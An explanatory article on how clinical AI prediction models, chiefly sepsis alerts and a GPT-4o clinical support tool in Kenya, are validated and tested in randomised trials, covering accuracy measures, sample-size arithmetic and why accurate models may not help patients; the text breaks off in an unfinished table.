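# Which clinical AI models reach patients: the limits of randomised trials and the alternatives to them

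## How a clinical prediction model works and how it is tested

A clinical prediction model turns a patient's data into a risk score or classification meant to guide care. Doctors have used simple versions for decades, often as a table of points on paper. Many newer ones use machine learning, in which a program derives the scoring rule from past patients' records, and run inside the electronic health record, the hospital's system for storing and displaying patient data. One model estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant before surgery. Others monitor all of a hospital's patients for signs of deterioration. Epic Systems, an American company that sells health record software, counted 731 hospitals using the current version of its sepsis model in August 2025, as Wong, Currey and colleagues note in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction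 Model* (2026).

A hospital needs to know whether its patients do better when clinicians see the score. The most reliable way to find out is a randomised trial, which randomly assigns patients, clinicians or hospitals to care with or without the model and compares the results. But such trials take years, developers keep revising their models in the meantime, and most models reach patients without one. Researchers have therefore proposed quicker sources of evidence, including hidden test runs on live data and the reuse of finished trials.

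### One sepsis alert from start to finish

In sepsis, the body damages its own organs in response to an infection. Sepsis kills roughly 11 million people a year, and many developers have tried to predict it because antibiotics and fluids work better when given early. COMPOSER, a sepsis model, went live in two emergency departments in San Diego in December 2022. It is a useful example because *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes every step between the data and the patient.

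Once an hour, the software collects each patient's vital signs, laboratory results, age, sex, existing illnesses and medications. A neural network converts these into a score for the risk that sepsis will begin within the next four hours. If the data differ too much from the cases in the training records, the software labels the patient "indeterminate" and sends no alert. A score above a fixed threshold triggers an alert, but the nurse sees it only on opening that patient's chart. The alert lists the main reasons for the score, and the nurse can answer that no infection is suspected, that treatment or a work-up is already in progress, or that they will notify the doctor immediately. Nurses chose to notify the doctor about 55% of the time and left about 6% of alerts unanswered. The doctor then decides whether to order antibiotics, fluids or further tests.

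A clinical prediction model affects patients only by changing what doctors and nurses do. It has no effect if nobody reads the score, or if it alerts a doctor about a patient they are already treating. Its effect is the difference between what clinicians do with the score and what they would have done without it, so examining the score alone cannot reveal it.

Boussina and colleagues estimated that a typical 80-year-old man received antibiotics 7.7 hours after arrival if the nurse responded to the alert by promising to notify the doctor, and 14.5 hours after arrival if the nurse responded that they suspected no infection. The alert does not account for the whole difference, because a nurse who suspects no infection usually has a patient with fewer signs of one, and such patients would wait longer for antibiotics even without an alert.

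The mortality figures are similarly difficult to interpret. In the five months after launch, 9.5% of patients with sepsis died in hospital. The researchers compared this with the 11.4% predicted by a statistical forecast from earlier months, and estimated that 22 more patients survived because of the model. However, the actual death rate before launch was 10.3%, so more than half of the 1.9-point improvement depends on the forecast that deaths would otherwise have risen. Mortality also fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals. The forecast accounted for season, age, illness severity and COVID-19, and may well be right. But both departments switched the model on at the same time, so there were no comparable patients without alerts to check it against.

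### Measures of accuracy

Most published evidence on prediction models concerns the first half of this path, from data to score. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, evaluated the second version of Epic's sepsis model at three hospitals in the Boston area. The model gives each patient a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and each health system chooses the score at which an alert appears. Scaled down to 1,000 hospital stays, their results at a threshold of 25 are as follows.

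| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 20 | 120 | 140 |
| No alert | 13 | 847 | 860 |
| Total | 33 | 967 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags, here 20 of 33 (about 61%). Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the model does not flag, here 847 of 967 (about 88%). Clinicians experience the positive predictive value, which is the share of alerts that are correct. Here it is 20 of 140 (about 14%), or six false alerts for every true one. This value depends heavily on how common the condition is. If a third of the patients had sepsis, about seven in ten alerts would be correct at the same sensitivity and specificity.

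Lowering the threshold catches more cases but also causes more false alarms. The San Diego team set its threshold to catch 80% of sepsis cases. In earlier work, about one alert in five was correct at that level. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues argue in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) that the threshold should be chosen on medical rather than statistical grounds, because it determines how much unnecessary treatment is acceptable. For the ovarian tumour model, a threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each one that a patient with cancer needs.

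AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. Random ranking would give 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. The table yields 33 × 967 = 31,911 pairs of one patient with sepsis and one without. At the AUROC of 0.86 that Tuttle and colleagues found, the patient with sepsis has the higher score in about 27,400 of these pairs.

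The AUROC of 0.86 depends on which of a patient's many scores the researchers count. They used the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began, or the highest of the whole stay for patients who never developed it. They then repeated the analysis hour by hour, checking each time whether sepsis began within the next eight hours. The AUROC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. The hourly analysis is closer to what staff experience on a shift.

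Calibration is how closely predicted risks match the rates at which the event occurs. Among patients to whom a well-calibrated model assigns a 10% risk, about one in ten will develop the condition. Across all 1,000 patients in the table, the predicted risks should average 3.3%. AUROC does not measure calibration, and Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every predicted risk by 100 would leave it unchanged, although patients at very high risk of cancer would then fall below the threshold for surgery. Epic's score is not a probability, so a hospital has to use its own patients' data to work out what risk a score of 25 represents. Wong and colleagues found that the threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at one health system and 37 at another. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss a large share of its cases or send its staff too many alerts.

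### The usual sequence of tests

Recommendations for testing a model all follow much the same order. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* (2026), a review of models for choosing heart-rhythm drugs, divides this order into six stages.

1. Internal validation measures accuracy on patients from the same population that supplied the training data, often on records that the developers held back.
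2. External validation measures accuracy on patients from a place or period not used to build the model. It shows whether the model has learned something general or only the habits of one hospital.
3. A silent trial runs the model on live patient data while hiding its output from clinicians. It can reveal missing inputs, late scores and an unmanageable number of alerts.
4. In a small live pilot, some clinicians see the output, and researchers watch how they use it, override it or lean on it too much.
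5. A randomised trial compares care with and without the model.
6. Monitoring continues for as long as the model is in use, since patients and treatments change. The San Diego team rechecked COMPOSER's accuracy every two weeks and decided in advance how far it could fall before they would retrain the model.

In practice, models do not always go through these steps in order. COMPOSER went from silent operation and staff preparation to full use in both departments without a randomised trial. Epic released the second version of its sepsis model in 2022, and hundreds of hospitals were using it before Wong and colleagues published the first large external validation across several health systems, in February 2026. That study covered 227,091 hospital encounters and found AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92, but its design could not show whether the model saved lives.

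### What random assignment adds

A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out the possibility that something else changed and affected the results. Random assignment addresses this by letting chance alone decide who gets the model, so the groups will on average be alike in age, severity of illness and everything that nobody thought to record. For example, Sjövall and Persson (2022), in *Early prediction of sepsis in intensive care patients*, randomly divided 305 patients in a trial in Malmö, Sweden, into two groups. The algorithm made predictions for all of them but displayed its alerts for only one group. The other group was the control, whose care shows what happens without the model. If the groups' results differ by more than chance would readily produce, that is evidence that the alerts caused the difference.

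Chance can still produce a wrong result, so trial designers plan for two kinds of error. The false-positive rate of a trial is the probability that it will show an effect when the model has none; researchers usually set it at 5%. (This is separate from the model's own false alarms, the 120 patients in the table.) Statistical power is the probability that a trial will detect a real effect of a given size, and researchers usually aim for at least 80%. Suppose a model truly cut sepsis deaths from 11.4% to 9.5%, as in the San Diego estimate. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, a trial with 1,000 sepsis patients in each group would have less than a 30% chance of detecting that reduction. A small trial that finds no difference is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't work.

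Assigning single patients can also shrink the difference between the groups, because a nurse who receives alerts about half of the patients on a ward may grow more watchful with the other half. A cluster trial avoids this by assigning whole groups, such as all patients of one clinician or one ward. The SCREEN trial did this in five Saudi hospitals, with 45 wards and about 60,000 adults according to an NEJM summary. The alert ran on every ward from the start, but staff could see it only after their ward's randomly chosen starting date. Deaths in hospital within 90 days were significantly lower when staff could see the alert, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Electronic sepsis screening among patients admitted to hospital wards* (2024).

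SCREEN is strong evidence that a warning system can save lives, but not that machine learning can, because its alert followed a simple rule, firing when at least two of three bedside signs were abnormal. The *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial* reports that wards received training, feedback and audits along with the alert, so the trial measured their combined effect.

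A trial can measure a patient outcome, which is something that happens to the patient, such as death, or a process measure, which is something clinicians do. Many trials use process measures because they respond sooner and in more patients. Randomised trials of machine-learning sepsis alerts have had mixed results on process measures. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026), a systematic review, describes a cluster trial in Thailand in which the share of sepsis patients receiving antibiotics within an hour rose from 60.1% to 68.4%. Although the model's AUROC was 0.93, the median time to antibiotics fell only from 50 minutes to 46. Another review, *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* (2026), reports a randomised test of a septic shock alert that made no material difference to early treatment,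 which 39.0% of patients received in one group and 38.9% in the other.

### Models that write advice

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can also advise clinicians, but they produce text instead of a score. Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026) note in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* that a language model may answer the same question differently each time, which makes it hard to state exactly in a trial protocol what clinicians will receive. Sensitivity and specificity are also harder to calculate, since someone must first judge whether each piece of advice was right. As with a score, advice given to a clinician matters only if it changes what the clinician does, and a randomised trial can compare care with and without it.

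### Who can stop a model

A developer can withdraw or replace a model, but hospitals may keep using the old version. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version of Epic's sepsis model in August 2025, although Wong and colleagues found the second version more accurate at every site they studied. A regulator can keep some products off the market. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this mainly through clearance, its permission to sell a device judged substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Clearance rarely requires proof that a device benefits patients. HealthDay (2026) reported on an analysis that found evaluations of clinical effectiveness for only three of 1,357 authorised AI devices.

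Clinicians can overrule a model for one patient by dismissing its alert, but the hospital decides whether to switch it off for everyone. The University of Michigan paused Epic's sepsis alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) later showed in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* that the nurses' complaints fit a wider pattern. Daily alerts across the 24 hospitals had risen by 43% within weeks of the first COVID-19 cases, even though the hospitals had about a third fewer patients.

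## Why an accurate model may not help patients

A model can rank patients correctly and still leave them no better off. Clinicians may ignore its alerts or already know what they report, and those who act on an alert may have no effective treatment to offer. Using a model also changes the treatment patients receive, which changes the records hospitals use to check the model's accuracy. Those records can then make a helpful model appear to be failing or a harmful one appear to be working well.

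### Alerts that repeat what clinicians know

Epic reported AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.83 for the first version of its sepsis model, released in 2018. In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an outside evaluation in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that covered 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUROC of 0.63. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021). Only 12% of the patients with an alert had sepsis. These rates imply that the model raised an alert in roughly 6,900 stays, about 830 of which involved sepsis, and missed sepsis in about 1,700 others.

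In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh attributed the gap to how Epic had defined sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model built on that definition learns to predict what clinicians are about to notice anyway. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores produced after a clinician had intervened. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was mistaken. The two analyses measured different things, and only Michigan's is relevant to whether an alert can lead to earlier treatment.

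A later Michigan study of 77,000 adults made the effect of timing clearer. Donna Tjandra, Jenna Wiens and colleagues calculated the AUROC three times, each time discarding more of the later scores. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) gives the results:

- 0.87 with scores from the whole hospital stay
- 0.62 with only the scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis
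- 0.53 with only the scores from before anyone ordered a blood culture

The last figure is barely better than chance. The researchers suspected that the score rose largely because clinicians had begun to test for sepsis or treat it. The fall in AUROC does not prove this, because early readings contain less information and any model would do worse with them. But the low figure matters whatever its cause, because hospitals install early warning systems to detect sepsis in those early hours.

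Results elsewhere varied widely. Tuttle and colleagues cite outside evaluations of the first version with AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83.

This problem affects the second version much less. Wong and colleagues repeated their analysis using only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a body fluid culture or lactate (a blood test for poor circulation). The AUROC fell by no more than 0.03 at any of the four health systems. Among patients whom the model correctly flagged, the median alert came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before the clinicians' first action, depending on the health system. However, the study counted patients as having sepsis only if they eventually received cultures and antibiotics. These figures therefore leave out patients whose sepsis nobody recognised, who might gain most from an alert.

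### A simulation in which the less accurate model saves more lives

Even an early alert may go to a patient who gains little from it. In *Just Trial Once*, Chen and Oberst (2025) simulate a hospital where the more accurate of two models saves fewer lives. They use the example to introduce a method for evaluating new models with data from earlier trials.

The simulated hospital has four equally common types of patient, numbered 0 to 3. Type 0 patients are the most likely to develop the disease, but clinicians already watch them closely, so an alert raises their chance of survival by only 10 percentage points. An alert adds 50 points for the other types. Clinicians also respond better to a model they trust, so every alert adds a further 10 points multiplied by the model's accuracy.

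Model A alerts on types 0 and 1. Model B alerts on types 1, 2 and 3. A model is right about a patient if it alerts and the disease develops, or if it does not alert and the disease does not develop. The accuracy of each model is the average over the four types:

- Model A: (90% + 70% + 40% + 50%) ÷ 4 = 62.5%
- Model B: (10% + 70% + 60% + 50%) ÷ 4 = 47.5%

The trust bonus is therefore 6.25 points for each patient with an alert from Model A and 4.75 points for each with an alert from Model B. For example, a type 0 patient's chance of survival is 30% without an alert and 30 + 10 + 6.25 = 46.25% with an alert from Model A.

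| Patient type | Chance of disease | Survival with no model | Survival with Model A | Survival with Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 30% | 46.25% | 30% |
| 1 | 70% | 40% | 96.25% | 94.75% |
| 2 | 60% | 30% | 30% | 84.75% |
| 3 | 50% | 20% | 20% | 74.75% |
| Average | 67.5% | 30% | 48.1% | 71.1% |

Model B is wrong more than half the time, yet 23 more of every 100 patients survive with it than with Model A. Half of Model A's alerts are for patients who gain little from them.

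Model B's advantage over Model A does not come only from alerting on more patients (three quarters rather than half). A model that alerted only on types 1 and 2 would also be 47.5% accurate, and 57.4% of patients would survive, compared with 48.1% under Model A. Nor does the result depend on the exact size of the benefit, since the 50-point gain for types 2 and 3 could shrink to about 4 points before Model A caught up.

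The assumption about trust is more fragile. In the simulation, a 15-point drop in accuracy lowers each flagged patient's chance of survival by only 1.5 points. If staff stopped reading alerts from a model that was usually wrong, Model B would save nobody. The example shows that accuracy and benefit can diverge, but not how often they do, because Chen and Oberst chose the numbers. A real hospital would have to find out how much an alert helps each type of patient.

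### Alerts that clinicians do not act on

*Crossing the chasm from model performance to clinical impact* (Marwaha and Kvedar, 2022) describes low uptake by clinicians as a long-standing obstacle and attributes it partly to a lack of trust and to models whose reasoning is hard to follow. In some randomised trials, predictions did not change what clinicians did. *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Han, Acosta and colleagues, 2024) reports that doctors did not start more patients on drugs to prevent clots when they had a tool that identified which patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, were at high risk of a stroke. The review also describes a success, in which oncologists who saw predictions of their patients' risk of death had more conversations with them about serious illness.

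A negative result of this kind is often hard to interpret. In a Danish trial, speech recognition software analysed emergency calls and alerted the dispatcher if it detected a cardiac arrest. The alerts did not significantly raise the share of confirmed cardiac arrests that dispatchers recognised. *Clinical impact and quality of randomized controlled trials* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2021) lists the trial, which had a sample size of 5,242, among those without a significant benefit. Dispatchers may have disregarded the alerts or already recognised most of the arrests that the software detected. The main result alone does not show which explanation is correct, and the two would require quite different remedies.

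False alarms give clinicians a good reason to ignore a model. Wong and colleagues found that staff using the second version of Epic's sepsis model would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within the next 12 hours. Suppressing repeat alerts for eight hours greatly reduced the total number of alerts, but most of those left were still false.

### Alerts with no effective treatment behind them

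Clinicians may read an alert, believe it and still be unable to help the patient. In *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* (2019), Kelly, Karthikesalingam and colleagues at Google Health and DeepMind warn that greater accuracy does not necessarily lead to better outcomes, and they cite a randomised trial in childbirth. Midwives and doctors monitor labour with a cardiotocograph, which records the baby's heart rate and the mother's contractions. The trial found no improvement in outcomes for mothers or babies when software interpreted these recordings.

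Some alerts don't indicate which treatment to give. Zhou and colleagues describe a 2013 trial in which nurses received automated alerts about patients who were likely to need intensive care. The alerts brought no significant benefit. A nurse who receives such an alert still has to find out what is wrong with the patient and what might prevent a transfer to intensive care.

Marwaha and Kvedar argue that recent successful models have paired each possible result with a specific action. They found little research on how to choose those actions, which developers often select somewhat arbitrarily or leave to the clinician's judgement. A trial therefore tests the prediction and the action together, so the trial can fail even if the prediction is sound. In that case, a hospital should look for a better action before it pays for a more accurate model.

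### How a model's use changes its own data

Developers usually measure accuracy on patients whom clinicians treated without the model. Once the model is in use, clinicians act on its alerts and prevent some of the events it predicted. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) points out that this can make the model's predictions inaccurate.

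The 1,000 hospital stays in the previous section show how large the effect can be. The model raised 140 alerts, of which 20 were correct, and missed 13 cases. Suppose that clinicians responded to the 20 correct alerts and prevented sepsis in 10 of those patients. The hospital's records would count those 10 alerts as false, leaving 10 correct alerts and 130 false ones. The model's measured positive predictive value would fall from 14% to 7%, and its measured sensitivity from 61% (20 of 33) to 43% (10 of 23), even though it had helped 10 patients avoid sepsis.

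*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) reports the same pattern in simulations. When a model raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, its measured sensitivity was off by about 40% of the true value and its measured positive predictive value by about 65%. A hospital that trusted these figures might retrain or abandon a model that was working.

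Ansari and colleagues propose a correction that adds the prevented events back in. In the example above, 10 prevented cases across 140 alerts add 7 percentage points, which restores the positive predictive value to 14%. Nobody can observe a prevented case, so analysts have to estimate the number from the effect of the treatment. The estimate is reliable only if they have accounted for everything that influences both who receives treatment and who falls ill. A hospital could instead withhold alerts for randomly chosen patients and measure accuracy in that group, but Ansari and colleagues note that this becomes ethically difficult once clinicians rely on the alerts.

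The error can also run in the opposite direction and hide harm. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, imagine a hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and treats only the patients with the best predicted survival, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds radiotherapy from the patients who would benefit from it.

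As an invented example, suppose that half of the patients have slow-growing tumours, and that 60% of them survive for six months with or without radiotherapy. Of the patients with fast-growing tumours, 40% survive that long with radiotherapy and 20% without it. When everyone is treated, 50% of all patients survive and the model's AUROC is 0.60. Under the new policy, survival falls to 40% and the AUROC rises to 0.71. The model now separates survivors from non-survivors better because its use has shortened the lives of patients it predicted would die early.

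A change in AUROC after launch cannot be interpreted without knowing how clinicians use the score. Suppose that clinicians previously treated nobody and now treat patients with a high predicted risk of a heart attack. In the simplified setting that van Amsterdam and colleagues analyse, a fall in AUROC would indicate benefit and a rise would indicate harm. They also prove that a model that is well calibrated both before and after launch is useless for treatment decisions. If the predicted risks still match the event rates, the model has not changed patients' outcomes. These proofs assume that the model adds a single yes-or-no feature and that clinicians previously treated either everyone or nobody. Treatment is rarely so uniform in practice, so a hospital cannot infer benefit or harm from a change in AUROC alone.

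The study of Epic's second version had a related problem, because its alerts were live at all four health systems. An alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which are part of the study's definition of sepsis, so the alert itself can make a patient more likely to be counted as a case. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the model's accuracy. As reassurance, they note that recorded sepsis rates did not change significantly after the launch and that all four systems had already been using alerts from the first version in the same way.

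The comparison between the two versions is more prone to this bias. Clinicians saw only the second version's alerts while the first ran in the background, so any inflation would probably have favoured the second. The bias is unlikely to explain the whole difference, since AUROCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version and from 0.82 to 0.92 for the second.

### How often trials find a benefit

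Two reviews of randomised trials appear to disagree about how often prediction tools and other medical AI succeed. Zhou and colleagues examined 65 trials from 2010 to 2020, of which 25 (38%) found no significant benefit on their main endpoint. The tools had generally performed well before the trials, with a median AUROC of 0.83 in external validation where developers had reported it. Han and colleagues examined 86 trials from 2018 to 2023 and counted 70 (81%) as favourable.

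Most of the disagreement comes from what each review counted as AI. Zhou and colleagues included 37 trials of traditional statistical formulas, of which only 19 (51%) succeeded. Han and colleagues excluded such tools. Of the other 28 trials in Zhou and colleagues' review, 21 (75%) succeeded. Excluding the formulas therefore removes about two thirds of the gap between the reviews, and chance could easily explain the remaining six percentage points.

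Differences in endpoints might also matter, since showing that a tool detects more disease should be easier than showing that it improves patients' health. But Han and colleagues' results do not follow this pattern.

| Main endpoint | Trials | Favourable |
|---|---|---|
| Care management, such as time with blood sugar in the target range | 18 | 17 (94%) |
| Clinical decisions | 7 | 6 (86%) |
| Patient behaviour and symptoms | 15 | 12 (80%) |
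| Diagnostic yield or performance | 46 | 35 (76%) |

Trials of diagnostic performance had the lowest success rate. But none of the four categories covers deaths or complications separately, so readers cannot tell from the table how often AI improves the outcomes that matter most to patients. Over half of the trials measured diagnostic performance, often by whether doctors found more growths in the bowel. Finding more growths may prevent cancers, but these trials were not designed to measure that.

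Single-hospital trials made up 63% of the trials in the newer review and 51% in the older one. Even if they succeeded 20 percentage points more often than other trials, this difference would account for only about two points of the gap between the reviews' success rates. A more serious concern is that results from one hospital may not hold elsewhere.

Publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to publish successes more readily than failures, would inflate the success rate in both reviews, so it does little to explain the difference between them. Han and colleagues thought such bias was likely. If another 20 trials had failed and gone unpublished, including them would lower the success rate in their review from 81% to 66%.

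The quality of the trials is another reason for caution. Zhou and colleagues judged only 17 of their 65 trials to be at low risk of bias. In trials of machine-learning tools other than deep learning (which uses many-layered neural networks), the success rate was 25% when the risk of bias was low and 100% when it was high. The reported percentages imply that the 25% was one success in four trials, so this large difference is based on very few trials.

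*Randomized Clinical Trials of Machine Learning Interventions in Health Care* (Plana, Shung and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 41 trials and found that none met every item of CONSORT-AI, a checklist for reporting trials of AI. In 38 of them, the researchers had not analysed the model's errors. Without that analysis, it is hard to tell whether a trial failed because of the model's predictions or because of how clinicians used them.

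More recent evidence is still inconclusive. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues, 2026) covers 54 trials found in a search up to January 2026, of which 40 (74%) were positive. The most consistent results came from 22 trials of chatbots and adaptive apps, many of which help patients manage a chronic illness or keep to a treatment. Another 17 trials tested systems that recognise patterns in images or signals, and these consistently improved diagnostic accuracy. The remaining 15 tested tools that predict risk or advise on decisions, a group that includes sepsis alerts. Their results were mixed and depended on how well the tool fitted into clinicians' routine work.

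## Why trials of patient outcomes need so many patients

A trial would need about 4,100 sepsis patients in each group to confirm the drop in sepsis deaths that the San Diego team estimated, from 11.4% to 9.5%. Rarer outcomes, and models that change care for only a few patients, can raise the number above 100,000.

### The sample-size formula

Researchers decide how many patients to enrol before a trial starts. For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, such as death, the standard formula is:

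n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

- n is the number of patients in each arm (each of the groups that the trial compares).
- p₁ is the expected share of patients with the outcome without the model, and p₂ is the expected share with it.
- p(1 − p) measures how much a yes-or-no outcome varies by chance. It is largest when p is 50%.
- 1.96 sets the false-positive rate at 5%. A result counts as significant only if the difference between the arms is at least 1.96 times its standard error, the typical size of a difference due to chance.
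- 0.84 sets the power at 80%. For 90% power the figure is 1.28, and the trial needs about a third more patients.

Suppose an alert changes every patient's care and cuts deaths from 20% to 15%. The term in square brackets is 0.16 + 0.1275 = 0.2875. Dividing by 0.05² gives 115, and multiplying by 2.8² gives about 900 patients per arm.

The difference between the two rates matters most because the formula squares it. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of patients. This is why rare outcomes are so hard to study, even when the model prevents the same fraction of them:

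| Rate without the model | Rate with the model | Patients per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 900 |
| 2% | 1.5% | 10,800 |
| 0.2% | 0.15% | 110,000 |

### Models that change few patients' care

If the alert changes care for only one patient in ten, the risk of death for those patients still falls by 5 percentage points. But the average risk across all patients falls by only half a point, from 20% to 19.5%, and by the formula the trial then needs about 100,000 patients per arm. The other nine in ten patients receive the same care in both arms, so they add random variation to the comparison but no information about the alert, a problem statisticians call dilution.

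A trial can avoid dilution by running the software on everyone in the background and randomising only the patients whose care would change if the alert were shown. In this example, the hospital would screen about 18,000 patients to find 1,800 to randomise, instead of enrolling 200,000.

To enrol only patients whose care would differ, a trial must identify them in advance. If the trial compares two models, a computer can list the patients whom they classify differently. If it compares a model with no model, nobody knows in advance what each clinician would have done unaided. The closest substitute is to randomise only the patients who trigger an alert. Suppose one patient in five triggers an alert and half of the alerts change care. The average benefit among patients with alerts is then 2.5 points, and the trial needs about 3,800 of them per arm. That is four times as many as if it could enrol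 only patients whose care would change, but far fewer than the roughly 100,000 per arm it would need if it randomised all patients.

This shortcut can miss harm to the patients it leaves out, if staff are falsely reassured when no alert appears. It can also miss a benefit if clinicians learn from the alerts. In a Kenyan study discussed below, the share of visits that triggered a serious warning fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the warnings, apparently because they had begun to avoid the errors that caused them. Comparing only the visits with a warning would miss that improvement.

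### Patients who share a clinician

The formula assumes that patients' results are independent of each other. In a cluster trial they are not, because patients of the same clinician are all affected by that clinician's habits and skill, and often live in the same neighbourhood. A second patient of the same clinician therefore adds less information than a patient of a different one. To compensate, researchers multiply the number of patients the formula gives by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per cluster and ρ (the intracluster correlation) is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between clusters.

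Even a small ρ matters when clusters are large. With 91 patients per clinician and a ρ of 0.01, the multiplier is 1 + 90 × 0.01 = 1.9, so the trial that needed 900 patients per arm now needs about 1,700.

Each extra patient per clinician adds less information than the one before. One clinician's patients, however many there are, cannot provide more information than 1 ÷ ρ independent patients would, which is 100 in this example. Past a certain point, a cluster trial therefore has to enrol more clinicians to gain much more information.

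### The AI Consult trial in Kenya

The trial of AI Consult, one of the largest of a language model in routine care, had all of these problems. AI Consult uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes for mistakes during the visit. It shows a green signal if it finds no problem, yellow for advice and red for a critical concern. Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi, built it into its electronic records.

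In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool. Clinical officers hold a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The analysis covered 9,347 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency or higher-level care, and adverse events such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and physicians judged the reported events without knowing which group each patient was in.

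| Outcome | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Hospitalisation or death | 17 (0.4%) | 14 (0.3%) | 0.77 (0.30 to 1.94) |
| Appropriate diagnosis, as rated from notes | – | – | 1.74 (1.28 to 2.36) |
| Appropriate treatment plan, as rated from notes | – | – | 1.71 (1.25 to 2.34) |
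| Comprehensive notes | – | – | 1.68 (1.24 to 2.27) |

The odds of an event are the number of patients who have it divided by the number who don't, and the odds ratio compares the odds in the two groups. When events are rare, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the risks, so 0.77 means about 23% fewer treatment failures. The confidence interval, which is the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase, so the trial did not show whether the tool prevents treatment failures.

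For common events, an odds ratio exaggerates the change in risk. epocrates' *AI decision support sharpens primary care notes, treatment plans* (2026) told doctors that clinicians with the tool were about 70% more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and a sound plan. If half of the notes written without the tool had met that standard, an odds ratio of 1.7 would raise the share to 63%, an increase of about a quarter rather than 70%.

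The researchers planned the trial to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. With their cluster multiplier of 1.5 and an allowance for 10% of patients dropping out, the formula gives about 7,700 patients in total, and they aimed for 9,000. They attribute the limited precision partly to a lower event rate than expected, but the control group's rate was 2.0%, as planned. Their assumption that the tool might halve treatment failures did not hold.

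A rough calculation suggests that the tool was always unlikely to halve the rate of treatment failure. In an earlier study at the same clinics, between 35% and 45% of visits with the tool triggered a red alert. In the trial, clinicians followed red alerts at least partly about 77% of the time. If both figures apply, red alerts changed care in roughly 30% of visits. If failures were spread evenly across visits, preventing every failure in those visits would cut the overall rate only from 2% to 1.4%. The tool could do better if red alerts were concentrated among the patients most likely to get worse, or if yellow advice also helped. But many red alerts were probably for patients who would have recovered anyway.

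Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, similarly says in NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) that much of primary care deals with conditions that clear up with little treatment, so even a real improvement in clinical reasoning may barely change outcomes.

The follow-up was also too short to capture some benefits. In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), clinical officer Vyonne Njeri describes a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow signal prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect. Missing it might have done serious harm, but not necessarily within the 14 days of follow-up.

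### Why the raw and adjusted results disagree

Treatment failure was slightly more common with AI Consult (2.2% against 2.0%, a raw odds ratio of 1.08), yet the adjusted odds ratio favours AI Consult. Agweyu and colleagues do not explain the reversal, but it may have arisen because the two groups were spread very unevenly across the clinics. Their table of patients by clinic shows that at the Pipeline clinic, 585 patients saw a clinician without the tool and only 90 saw one with it. At Zimmerman, 401 patients saw a clinician without the tool and 1,088 saw one with it.

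If treatment fails more often at some clinics than others, an uneven split can reverse the overall comparison. Here is an invented example in which the tool cuts failures by a fifth at both of two clinics:

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
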